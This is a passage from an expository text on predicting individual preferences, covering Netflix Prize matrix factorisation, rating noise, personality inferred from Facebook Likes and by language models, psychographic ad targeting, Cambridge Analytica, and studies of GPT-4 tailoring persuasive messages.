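| Biases only, for Joe or Ann | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| With vectors, for Joe | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| With vectors, for Ann | 4.7 | 3.1 |

The biases put *Titanic* first for both users. The vectors keep it first for Ann and put the comedy first for Joe.

In a real system nobody decides what the factors mean. A program searches for the biases and vectors that minimise

Σ (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² + λ (sum of the squares of all biases and vector entries),

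where the first sum covers every known rating. One method holds the users' numbers fixed while it finds the best numbers for the films, then does the reverse, and repeats this several dozen times. The term with λ pulls the numbers towards zero unless enough ratings support them. Large models need this restraint. With 200 factors, the Netflix data would require nearly 100 million vector entries, about one for every rating, and an unrestrained model would fit accidents in the data. Some of the resulting factors match recognisable qualities, such as quirkiness or depth of character development, but others are "completely uninterpretable", as Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, put it.

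### Where the accuracy came from

Koren reports quiz-set scores for several increasingly complex models. The last column gives the share by which each model reduced squared error, compared with using each film's average rating as the prediction.

| Predictor | RMSE | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Film averages | 1.0540 | 0% |
| User and film biases that change over time | 0.9555 | 18% |
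| Cinematch | 0.9514 | 19% |
| The same biases, plus the number of films the user rated that day | 0.9278 | 23% |
| Matrix factorisation with 20 factors | 0.8914 | 28% |
| Best single matrix factorisation model | 0.8762 | 31% |
| Winning blend | 0.8554 | 34% |

A model with only biases could thus beat Cinematch, although, as Koren points out, it cannot produce personalised recommendations. It uses some information about the person, such as how generously they rate and whether they were in a good mood on a given day, but nothing about which kinds of film they prefer. A swap test between two equally generous people would hardly change its predictions. In the example above, swapping Joe and Ann would not change the predictions from biases, but would change those from vectors by 1.6 stars for *Titanic* and 0.9 for the comedy.

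Koren's explanation of why the number of films a person rated that day helps prediction also has little to do with taste. People who rate many films at once are often recalling films they saw long ago. Some popular films are remembered mainly by people who loved them, so their ratings are unusually high when given in bulk. Other films are remembered mainly as bad examples. Most of the benefit of using this number disappeared once a model included user and film vectors, so the percentages in the table measure overlapping contributions.

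None of these models represents what anyone believes about a film or why they like it. They succeed because they have so much directly relevant data. On average, each customer had given 209 ratings, all of the same kind as the held-out ones, and each film had received more than 5,600. If people who share Joe's past opinions disliked *Titanic*, a model can lower its prediction for him without representing his reasons. Contestants could add outside information about the films, but none of the leading teams used any. Feuerverger and colleagues suggest that the ratings were numerous enough to contain that information already.

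The language model that Ahn and colleagues tested had none of these advantages, and it explained far less of how people's answers differed from the average.

Some films were hard to predict even with this much evidence. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, examined the winning team's predictions film by film and found that *Napoleon Dynamite*, an offbeat comedy with 116,362 ratings, had the highest error (an RMSE of 1.1934) of any film with more than 50,000 ratings. Presumably the people who loved it and the people who hated it did not differ consistently in their ratings of other films.

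### How consistently people rate the same film

For *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009), Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver asked people to rate the same films on several occasions. The RMSE between a person's earlier and later ratings ranged from 0.557 to 0.816, depending on the comparison. Ratings of film trailers were also inconsistent. In *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), only 35% of participants rated trailers the same way every time, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

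The limit that this inconsistency sets is lower than the retest error itself. Suppose that each rating is a person's settled opinion plus a random error with variance σ², and that the errors on different occasions are independent. Two ratings of the same film then differ by two random errors, so their mean squared difference is 2σ². A predictor that knew the settled opinion exactly would face only one random error, and its mean squared error would be σ². The lowest possible RMSE is therefore

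retest RMSE ÷ √2,

or between 0.39 and 0.58 for the figures above.

This helps explain how a model combining many predictors of humour came closer to people's joke ratings than their own repeated ratings did, as Rosenbusch reports in *How well can psychological science predict laughter?*

The winner's error of 0.8554 was well above the estimated limit and above the whole range of retest errors. If those retest errors applied to Netflix's customers, the winner closed between 47% and 85% of the gap in squared error between predicting from film averages and matching people's own consistency. The comparison is rough because the people and conditions were different. Netflix's ratings were probably noisier, since they spanned years and several members of a household could share an account. Feuerverger and colleagues think the winning score was close to the best anyone could achieve with this data.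 That could be true even if people's opinions were quite stable, since past ratings may not contain enough information to infer them.

Noise also makes small differences between predictors hard to interpret. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* shows that two systems can switch rank when they are tested on people's second ratings instead of their first. The Netflix contest ended with test scores of 0.856704 for the winner and 0.856714 for the runner-up. The rules counted only four decimal places, so the two teams tied, and the winner took the prize because it had submitted its entry twenty minutes earlier.

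People with unusual tastes may suffer most from noisy measurements. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies a model in which people belong to a majority or a minority and the system observes their type imperfectly. To take a simple case, suppose that 70% of people prefer comedies and 30% prefer documentaries, and that the system's evidence identifies a person's preference correctly 65% of the time. Even when the evidence points to documentaries, the probability that the person prefers them is only

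(0.30 × 0.65) ÷ (0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.35) = 44%.

A system that always recommends the likelier favourite would recommend comedies to everyone.

### Recommenders against friends and partners

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, in *Making sense of recommendations* (2019), compared recommender systems with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The systems did better than strangers, friends and family members, even though knowing someone ought to help in predicting what they find funny.

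Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, described one of the experiments in Valley News (2016) before the study was published. The experiment involved 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives.

1. Both members of a pair separately rated the same 12 jokes.
2. Each then saw the other's ratings of four jokes, chosen at random.
3. Each predicted the other's ratings of the remaining eight.

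The recommender received the same four ratings. It had also learned from 454 people's ratings how reactions to any four of the jokes related to reactions to the others. A later account of the research, *It's No Joke*, mentions 75 pairs, 71% of whom had known each other for more than five years. The recommender picked the jokes that people found funniest 61% of the time, compared with 57% for human predictors.

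The algorithm knew how funny hundreds of people had found each joke, while a spouse had mainly their own reaction to go on. This could account for much of the algorithm's lead of four percentage points, so the lead doesn't establish that it understood anyone's sense of humour better than a spouse did. Similarly, guessing the most common treatment wish can be as accurate as asking a patient's relatives to predict what the patient would want. A fairer comparison would show the human predictors each joke's average rating, or subtract that average before scoring either side.

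People were nevertheless reluctant to rely on the algorithm. Yeomans and colleagues attribute this partly to people finding human recommendations easier to understand.

### New users and other kinds of choice

Matrix factorisation cannot tailor predictions to a person who has not rated anything. With no ratings, a user's bias and vector are both zero, and the prediction reduces to μ + bᵢ, essentially the film's average. A new film poses a similar problem because the model depends on ratings from other people, and the film has none yet.

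The first few ratings help only a little. In a simple version of Koren's method, the user bias is

bᵤ = (sum of the differences between the user's ratings and μ + bᵢ) ÷ (10 + number of ratings).

If someone consistently gives films one star more than expected, the estimated bias is 0.09 after one rating, 0.5 after ten and 0.91 after a hundred. This caution is sensible because one high rating may reflect only an unusually good film or a good mood. Koren notes that people who rate few films are harder to predict, and the contest deliberately included many of them. His models also used which films a person chose to rate, whatever the ratings were, because that choice gives some indication of taste.

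A user vector also has no meaning outside the films it was trained on. A model can multiply Joe's −0.6 for romance by a film's romance score, but a joke or a survey question has no such score. To predict his responses to those from his film ratings, a researcher would need people who had both rated films and responded to the new items, and their ratings would have to be related to their responses.

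Success with film ratings is therefore weak support for a personalised patient preference predictor. The Netflix data had an average of 209 ratings per user, but a patient facing a decision about life support has usually made no earlier decisions of that kind. Other patients' answers to the same question may be available, but a prediction based on the average already uses them.

### Sequential, generative and language-model recommenders

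Matrix factorisation treats a person's history mainly as a collection of ratings, while sequential recommenders use the order of events. They take a list of what someone watched, bought or clicked on and estimate the probability of each possible next item, much as a language model estimates the next word. If a person has just finished the second film of a trilogy, the third becomes a likely choice, even if their overall tastes have not changed. Generative recommenders produce the next item, or a code that stands for it, piece by piece instead of scoring a list of candidates.

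New methods have not always improved on older ones. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often outperformed six of those. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) showed in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that researchers had been comparing their models with poorly tuned versions of an older method, matrix factorisation. When carefully tuned, it outperformed every newer method's published result on a widely used set of ten million film ratings.

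Larger systems have since produced clearer gains. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues at Meta, 2024) reports that a generative recommender with 1.5 trillion parameters improved results in live tests by 12.4%. That gain is over the company's existing system, so it doesn't measure how much of the recommender's total accuracy comes from knowing the individual.

Language models can make recommendations from a written description of someone's history. Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, asked models of various sizes to predict ratings. Without further training, the models did worse than conventional recommenders that had access to other users' ratings. After training on a fraction of that data, they did about as well or better. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the first result may not hold for current ones. The comparison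 still indicates that much of a recommender's success depends on other people's choices. A language model has an advantage with a new film because it can use a plot summary or a review before anyone has rated it.

Companies are also trying to reuse what they learn about a person. In March 2025, according to AI Engineer's *Recommendation systems*, Ko-Jen Hsiao, Yesu Feng and Sudarshan Lamkhede described a Netflix model that learns from viewing histories and the content itself, and that several of the company's recommenders can build on. This transfer happens within one service, where the same people and many of the same titles appear in each task, and is much easier than using film viewing to predict someone's medical or political opinions.

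### Clicks and considered preferences

The Netflix Prize used ratings, in which people said what they thought of a film. Most recommenders now learn from records of what people do, which are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. Hu, Koren and Volinsky point out in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* that viewing and purchase records contain no direct statement of preference and little evidence of dislike. Someone who has not watched a film may dislike it or may never have heard of it. The records also depend on what was recommended to people earlier. AI Engineer notes that the developers of GroupLens, an early recommender, already recognised that testing systems on articles selected by one recommender could be unfair to others.

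*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), which Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan of the joke study wrote with Manish Raghavan, identifies a further problem. In its model, a person has an impulsive side, which responds to immediate appeal, and a reflective side, which considers longer-term value. A platform that sincerely wants to benefit its users but observes only how much they consume can't readily tell whether they stay because the content is valuable or because they find it hard to stop. By promoting whatever keeps people longest, it may make them worse off.

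Someone might plan to watch one episode before bed but watch four every night. A system that predicts four will always be right about what they watch. But if they would say the next morning that one had been enough, it would be wrong about what they wanted on reflection. Its accuracy in predicting what they watch doesn't measure its accuracy in predicting their considered preference. Measuring that would require asking about the preference itself.

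Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a platform cannot treat every click as evidence of benefit, because people sometimes behave in ways they would not endorse on reflection. One might object that what people say on reflection is no more authoritative than what they do, since some people who say they would like to watch more documentaries would be bored by them. But the argument does not depend on stated wishes always being right.

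Preferences can also change too slowly for a recommender to detect. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes Knight's mathematical model, whose main example is hip-hop. Many listeners who were accustomed to rock and roll disliked hip-hop at first and took years to appreciate it. Recommenders usually test content over weeks or months, so if one had been dominant in the 1980s, it might have correctly predicted the early dislike, stopped recommending hip-hop, and kept listeners from developing a taste for it. The study had no participants, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does.

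## Personality predicted from Facebook Likes

A personality score is meant to apply more widely than a user vector from a film recommender, which has no meaning outside films. Most researchers score people on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People normally get their scores by rating statements about themselves. In the 2010s, researchers began inferring the scores from Facebook Likes, which users click to show they approve of a band, brand or post.

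### Turning Likes into trait scores

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app through which volunteers took psychological tests and shared their profiles. Its method is closely related to matrix factorisation. Michal Kosinski later tested language models on false-belief stories.

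1. They made a table with a row for each of 58,466 users and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and entered a 1 wherever a user had liked something and a 0 elsewhere.
2. They compressed the table until 100 numbers summarised each user's Likes.
3. They fitted a regression, which gives each of these numbers a weight for predicting a trait.
4. They tested the regression on users whom they had left out when fitting it.

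The model can predict a person's personality from their Likes only because its weights were fitted to data from tens of thousands of people who supplied both. Nobody has to understand why a particular Like goes with a particular trait. For example, liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and people who liked "Hello Kitty" tended to be high in openness and low in conscientiousness.

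Across people, the correlation between scores predicted from Likes and self-rated scores was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.30 for the other three traits. When people took the openness test twice, their two scores had a correlation of only 0.50, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes were roughly as informative about openness as the test itself. That conclusion is too generous because, if the errors on the two occasions are independent, a perfect predictor of people's settled openness would have a correlation of √0.50, or 0.71, with a single test score. The predictions from Likes reached 61% of that limit, compared with 86% of the retest correlation. For the other traits, they reached only about half of the retest correlation.

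### The computer against friends and family

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, compared such predictions with the judgments of people who knew the volunteers. The sample was 86,220 myPersonality users who had completed a 100-item questionnaire, and a regression again predicted their trait scores from their Likes. Users could invite Facebook friends and relatives to judge them on a 10-item questionnaire. Among them, 17,622 users had one judge each, and another 14,410 had two. Averaged over the five traits, the correlation with self-ratings was 0.56 for the computer and 0.49 for the human judges.

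The computer's accuracy depended on how many Likes it had. *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge press release about the study, lists how many Likes the computer needed to outperform each type of judge.

| Judge | Likes needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or housemate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

The average user had about 227 Likes, enough for the computer to predict personality better than a parent but not better than a spouse. Heavy users raise that average, however. In the 2013 sample, the mean was 170 Likes and the median only 68, so the computer would have done about as well as a friend for a typical user in that sample.

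The spouses in this table did not judge the same people as the computer. The figures for different types of judge come from Connelly and Ones (2010), a meta-analysis of 263 samples in which acquaintances or strangers rated someone's personality. It included only studies that measured accuracy on one trait across many people, and excluded those that measured accuracy about one person across many traits. Youyou and colleagues used the same kind of measure, on which knowing the average score does not improve a judge's result. Information about group membership could still have improved the computer's result, since age and gender are both related to personality. In the 2013 study, Likes distinguished men from women 93% of the time and had a correlation of 0.75 with age.

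The figure of 0.56 may also overstate the accuracy of the predictions. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists lower correlations for the same study, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.51 for openness, with an average of 0.43. The higher figure probably includes a correction for measurement error, which estimates what the correlation would be if the questionnaires were perfectly reliable. Connelly and Ones made the same kind of correction. It is reasonable for comparing judges, but anyone predicting a person's actual questionnaire score should expect the lower accuracy.

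### What a correlation of 0.56 means for one person

The square of 0.56 is 0.31, so the computer's predictions account for 31% of the variation in people's scores. The friends' judgments account for 24%. What remains is the prediction error, whose standard deviation, as a fraction of the original one, is

√(1 − 0.56²) = 0.83.

Suppose the computer predicts that Maria is one standard deviation above average in extraversion, which would make her more extraverted than about 84% of people. If scores follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that her real score is between −0.6 and 2.6, which is 1 ± (1.96 × 0.83). At the bottom of this range she would be less extraverted than 73% of people, and at the top she would be more extraverted than 99%. The chance that she is below average is 11%. Without any information about her, the range would run from −1.96 to 1.96, so the prediction moves the range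 up but makes it only 17% narrower.

Few people would get a prediction as definite as Maria's, since only about 4% would have a predicted score that high with a correlation of 0.56. With a correlation of 0.43, her range widens slightly, to between −0.8 and 2.8.

By the same arithmetic, the computer is only slightly more accurate than a friend. If each only has to say whether someone is above or below average on a trait, the computer would be right about 69% of the time and the friend about 66%. W. W. Norton's *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment* uses a conversion that gives higher figures, in which a correlation of 0.30 means 65 correct judgments in 100. By that rule, the computer would be right 78% of the time and the friend about 75%. But the rule treats everyone as either high or low on a trait, and most people are somewhere in the middle.

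### Does the computer know people better than their friends do?

The study tested predictions of five numbers that summarise how people describe themselves. This is much narrower than the researchers' suggestion, in the University of Cambridge press release, that such a system could come to know people better than those nearest to them do. The regression was trained on thousands of other people's Likes and their answers to the same questionnaire, whereas the friends had never seen anyone's answers. The friends also had only ten items, two per trait, to express what they knew, so a friend who knows that Maria is talkative at work and silent at parties has to settle on one rating.

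Knowing someone's trait scores is also different from knowing what they believe or will choose. Whether Maria will come to a party on Saturday depends partly on her extraversion, but also on whether she has an exam on Monday and who else is going. Her friends may know these things, but the five trait scores don't include them.

Youyou and colleagues found that the computer's trait scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than friends' ratings did. For some outcomes, the scores predicted better than even people's ratings of themselves. That would be surprising if the computer had only learned to imitate self-descriptions, so the results are evidence that it did more than match people's questionnaire answers.

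Another explanation is possible because Likes contain direct information about some of these outcomes. In the 2013 study, Likes distinguished Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time without any personality score. The press release gives *The Daily Show*, a satirical news programme, as a typical Like of "liberal and artistic" people. A trait score built from such Likes contains some political information and may predict political attitudes for that reason. Physical health is harder to explain this way, so this explanation probably doesn't account for the whole result.

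Two computer judgments of the same person also agreed more closely than two friends' judgments did. This is weaker evidence, because similar models can share the same mistakes, while two friends may disagree because they have each seen a different side of someone. Although the friends used a short questionnaire, they were about as accurate as judges in earlier research. The researchers concede that people may remain better at judging traits that leave no digital trace or that require subtle thinking.

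### Later estimates

Meta-analyses have since found such predictions to be less accurate. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found average correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag found an overall correlation of 0.34 across 23 studies that used only Facebook data. Predictions were more accurate when researchers included demographic data or combined several kinds of data, such as Likes and the text of posts. Seventeen of the 23 studies used myPersonality data, so their results are not fully independent.

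Hinds and Joinson (2024), in *Digital data and personality*, reviewed research on human and computer judges of personality. The average correlation between human judgments and self-ratings ranged from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. For computer judgments it was 0.30, based on 42 studies. Humans were therefore more accurate in this review, whereas Youyou and colleagues found computers more accurate, but the review is not a direct comparison because the human and computer studies involved different participants and methods.

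A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores and narrows the range of likely scores for one person by only 6%. Marengo and Montag conclude that the predictions are too inaccurate for assessing individuals but may be useful for groups. An advertiser who tailors messages to inferred traits only needs the predictions to be right on average across a group.

### Language models reading people's posts

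The Likes regressions needed thousands of people with known scores. A language model might not need them, since its training text already includes a great deal about how extraverted or anxious people write. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models, including GPT-4, could label writers as high or low on each trait. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and detailed prompts led the models to label traits as present too often. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) also reports limited agreement when models estimated exact trait scores from interviews.

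In November 2026 the first of these teams, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, published a more informative test, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. It used 125 myPersonality users who had each written at least 25 Facebook posts, averaging about 870 words per person. The researchers gave GPT-4 and three small open-weight models (Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) one user's posts at a time and had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as that user. They converted the answers into trait scores from 1 to 5 and measured how far these were from the user's own scores. They also ran each model without the posts to find its default answers.

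The study's main baseline was a score drawn at random from the distribution in an earlier sample of more than 130,000 people. This is easy to beat, because the average error of a random draw is about 1.4 times that of giving everyone the mean. The last column of the table therefore adds a rough estimate of the error from giving everyone the 125 users' average score, calculated from the spread of those users' scores.

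| Trait and model | With posts | Without posts | Random draw | Average for everyone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Openness, Gemma | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Agreeableness, GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Agreeableness, Llama | 0.68 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Neuroticism, Gemma | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.60 |

All five combinations beat the random draw, but none clearly beat the estimated average. Gemma did slightly better without reading the person's posts. The posts greatly improved Llama's estimates of agreeableness, but mostly by correcting a very poor default answer. They helped GPT-4 on both traits, though only by 0.08 or 0.09 points.

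An average error can also hide large errors for some users. For openness, GPT-4's error was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most of the users were open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that predicts fairly high openness for everyone will do well with most of them and badly with the rest. Di Cursi and colleagues found the same weakness in many other combinations. Predictions for people with unusual scores stayed near the middle of the scale, or were good at one end and poor at the other.

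Even a good predictor would make some of these errors. The most extraverted quarter of a population averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, but a predictor making ideal use of evidence that correlates 0.56 with extraversion would place them only 0.71 above it on average. Errors at the extremes therefore don't prove that a model ignored the person's posts. Comparing its predictions with and without them is a better test. Di Cursi and colleagues chose not to report correlations across people. These would have shown whether the models put the users in roughly the right order, and would have allowed a comparison with the Likes studies.

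There were exceptions. When GPT-4 answered the whole questionnaire at once, the posts improved its predictions of agreeableness in more than one part of the range, especially for the least agreeable users. Llama and Mistral made some use of the posts in predicting conscientiousness. But as GPT-4 read more of the six longest collections of posts, its errors sometimes fell, sometimes rose and often hardly changed.

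In a further experiment, the models were given the user's actual trait scores instead of posts and had to answer the questionnaire to match. GPT-4 did this well for extraversion and neuroticism, including for users with very high or low scores, but less consistently for the other traits. The three small models' answers often still drifted towards the middle. Their trouble with the posts can't have been only a failure to detect personality in writing, since they also struggled when given the correct scores.

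All four models were much weaker than the best available by November 2026. Di Cursi and colleagues expect newer models to do better, particularly with long texts and explicit profiles.

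## Personality-targeted advertising and AI persuasion

Advertisers have tried to use trait predictions like these for psychographic targeting, which means choosing messages for people based on their inferred personality or values. Advertisers need the predictions to be right only on average, so studies of targeting seldom check a prediction about someone against what that person thinks. Instead, they compare the average effect of tailored messages with that of other messages, and the results depend heavily on what those other messages are.

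### Three campaigns on Facebook

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers select people associated with a particular Like, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used the myPersonality data to calculate the average trait scores of the people who had each Like, and chose Likes with especially high or low averages. For example, "Stargate" and "Computers" indicated introversion, and "Making People Laugh" indicated extraversion. A single Like was enough to place someone in an audience, so the campaigns used much less information about each person than the models that predicted personality from all of a user's Likes. Matz and colleagues consider their results conservative for that reason.

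In two of the campaigns, the researchers wrote ads for people at each end of one trait and showed both kinds of ad to both audiences. One advertised a British beauty retailer to introverted and extraverted women, and the other advertised a crossword app to people low and high in openness. The table gives purchases per million women reached and app installations per thousand users reached, calculated from the campaign totals.

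| Audience | Ad written for this audience | Ad written for the opposite audience |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 159 | 81 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 144 | 114 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Women who saw the ad that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something (95% interval 1.25 to 1.90), though no more likely to click. Purchases were so rare that this 54% increase amounts to about 53 extra buyers for every million women reached. For the crossword app, a matching ad made people 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install.

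The remaining campaign was for a bubble-shooting game. The company already advertised to fans of similar games, who were rather introverted as a group. The researchers compared its usual ad, which promised "intense action", with one that offered a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. The calmer ad brought 30% more clicks and 15% more installations. However, no extraverted audience saw the two ads, so the calmer one may have worked better on everybody. Matz and colleagues report further analyses that suggest this was not the whole explanation.

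### The best single message

The gains in the beauty and crossword campaigns are differences between ads that matched the viewer's personality and ads that didn't. An advertiser could also show everyone the ad that works better overall. Like the item-mean baseline, this strategy uses no information about the person.

A rough calculation from the table assumes that the two audiences in each campaign were equal in size. Targeted beauty ads sold to 151 women per million. Showing every woman the introverts' ad would have sold to 136, so targeting added 11%, not 54%. Even this gain is uncertain, because it comes entirely from the extraverts, and chance could explain the difference between their responses to the two ads (p ≈ 0.09). For the crossword app, the ad written for people low in openness did at least as well with both audiences. Showing it to everyone would have brought 7.5 installations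 per thousand users, against 7.2 with targeting. An advertiser would have to test both ads to learn this, but online tests are cheap.

Knowing the person can help only if the best message differs from person to person. If message A would move everyone's opinion by 4 points and message B would move everyone's by 3, the best policy is to send everyone A, and perfect knowledge of each person adds nothing.

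Now suppose that half the audience are optimists and half are pessimists. A moves optimists by 6 points and pessimists by 2, while B moves optimists by 1 and pessimists by 5. The averages are still 4 and 3, but sending each person the message that suits them now gains 5.5 points. In general, the most that knowledge of the person can add is

E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b]),

where a and b are the effects that the two messages would have on a person, and E means the average over everyone. This is 0 when everyone responds alike and 1.5 with the optimists and pessimists.

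Imperfect knowledge adds less. If a persuader can tell optimists from pessimists 70% of the time and always acts on its guess, it gains 4.3 points, only 0.3 more than if it had sent everyone A. If it is right less than 62.5% of the time, it would do better to send everyone A. A small gain from targeting can therefore mean that the persuader knows people poorly or that people barely differ in how they respond, and we can't tell which from the gain alone.

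### Who decided which users saw which ad

Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson raised a different objection in a 2018 letter. Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned users to ads. An advertiser on Facebook specifies an audience, and Facebook's delivery system selects which members see the ad, favouring those predicted to respond. Two ads aimed at the same group of introverts can therefore reach different people within it. If the system showed one ad to women who often buy cosmetics online and the other to women who only like looking at them, purchases would differ even if the wording had no effect.

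Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. The design of the beauty campaign gives them some support. Each audience bought more after seeing the ad matched to its personality. If the system had found better customers for only one of the ads, that ad would have sold more to both audiences, so the system would have had to favour the matching combinations to produce this result. The result also held when the researchers controlled for age.

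But the delivery system can use far more information than age, and it distributed the ads unevenly. Among people low in openness, the matching crossword ad reached 18,210 users and the other ad reached 8,926. Because users weren't randomly assigned to ads, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from matching the wording to personality.

A more recent experiment took the final choice of ad away from Facebook. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American users to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had selected with ads it had originally shown to other people, which makes this a swap test of Facebook's own targeting. In the control group, the extension replaced each ad with itself. Over six weeks, the group with swapped ads clicked on ads less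 than the control group, by 0.25 standard deviations. Facebook's information about its users therefore helps it choose ads they are more likely to click, although some of that information may be as basic as their age. The swapped ads were for different products, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same product sells better when its ad suits the customer's personality.

### What Cambridge Analytica did

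Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, made psychographic targeting famous. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* recounts that in 2016 the company's chief executive, Alexander Nix, was promoting its supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. Some of its data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who had collected information about Facebook users through an app.

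The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the company and its parent, SCL. It reviewed 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents to try to reconstruct how the company had processed personal information. In its final letter to Parliament, ICO (2020) described fairly ordinary methods applied to a great deal of data. The company bought commercially available records, mainly about millions of American voters, that contained more than 130 billion data points by one estimate. It combined these with the Facebook data and built its models mostly with "off the shelf" analytical tools. Some of the company's staff were concerned about its leaders' public statements about its influence.

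The investigation found no involvement by Cambridge Analytica in the UK's referendum on EU membership beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party. This contradicts *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which lists the Vote Leave campaign among the company's work. AggregateIQ, a firm associated with Cambridge Analytica, did place ads for Vote Leave. It used Facebook's standard tools to find users who resembled people already in the campaign's records.

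The International Institute of Communications' *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data* (2020) quotes the Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, calling the methods mainly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology". Its headline is more favourable to the company than the letter is. The ICO concluded that the company's poor data practices would probably have led to further regulatory action if it had continued trading. SCL Elections had already been fined £18,000 for failing to comply with an enforcement notice, and Nix was disqualified as a company director for seven years. The investigation was about data protection, and the letter gives no estimate of how accurately the models predicted individual voters or whether the advertising changed any votes.

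### Messages for the right and the wrong person

Advertisers once needed a writer for every version of a message, but a language model can write a new one for each recipient, which makes much finer targeting affordable. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether this tailoring makes messages more persuasive. They built a web application that inserted participants' demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions and immediately showed each participant a message of about 200 words on a political issue.

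Some participants read a message tailored to their true details, and others read one tailored to false details. A third group read an untargeted message, which GPT-4 wrote without any information about the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

| Issue | True details | False details | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
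| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, correctly targeted messages were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. The difference was 1.37 points in favour of untargeted messages, which could easily be chance (p = 0.226). Each extra detail about the reader added an average of 0.13 points, which could also be chance (p = 0.20), and messages based on nine details did not reliably outperform messages based on one.

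The false details work as a swap test and the untargeted message as a baseline. On NATO, messages based on true details were almost six times as persuasive as those based on false ones, so GPT-4 was using the details and their accuracy mattered. Yet the untargeted message was more persuasive than either. Comparing only true and false details would have made targeting look very effective. Similarly, ToMnet did worse with another agent's embedding than with none.

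The tailoring was also not very noticeable. Most participants thought their message, whichever kind it was, would persuade both people like them and people unlike them.

### An opponent with personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Their 900 participants each had a short online debate with another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received demographic information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than when the opponent was a human without it.

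Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If participants had a 50% chance of reaching a given level of agreement after debating an uninformed human, they would have a 64% chance after debating the informed GPT-4. The interval corresponds to chances from 56% to 72%, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

The comparison changes two things, since the opponent is a language model instead of a person and also has personal data. The 81.2% therefore does not measure the value of the data, which is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. GPT-4 without the data was not clearly more persuasive than a human, which suggests that the data helped. But even when two results differ only slightly, one can be statistically significant and the other not.

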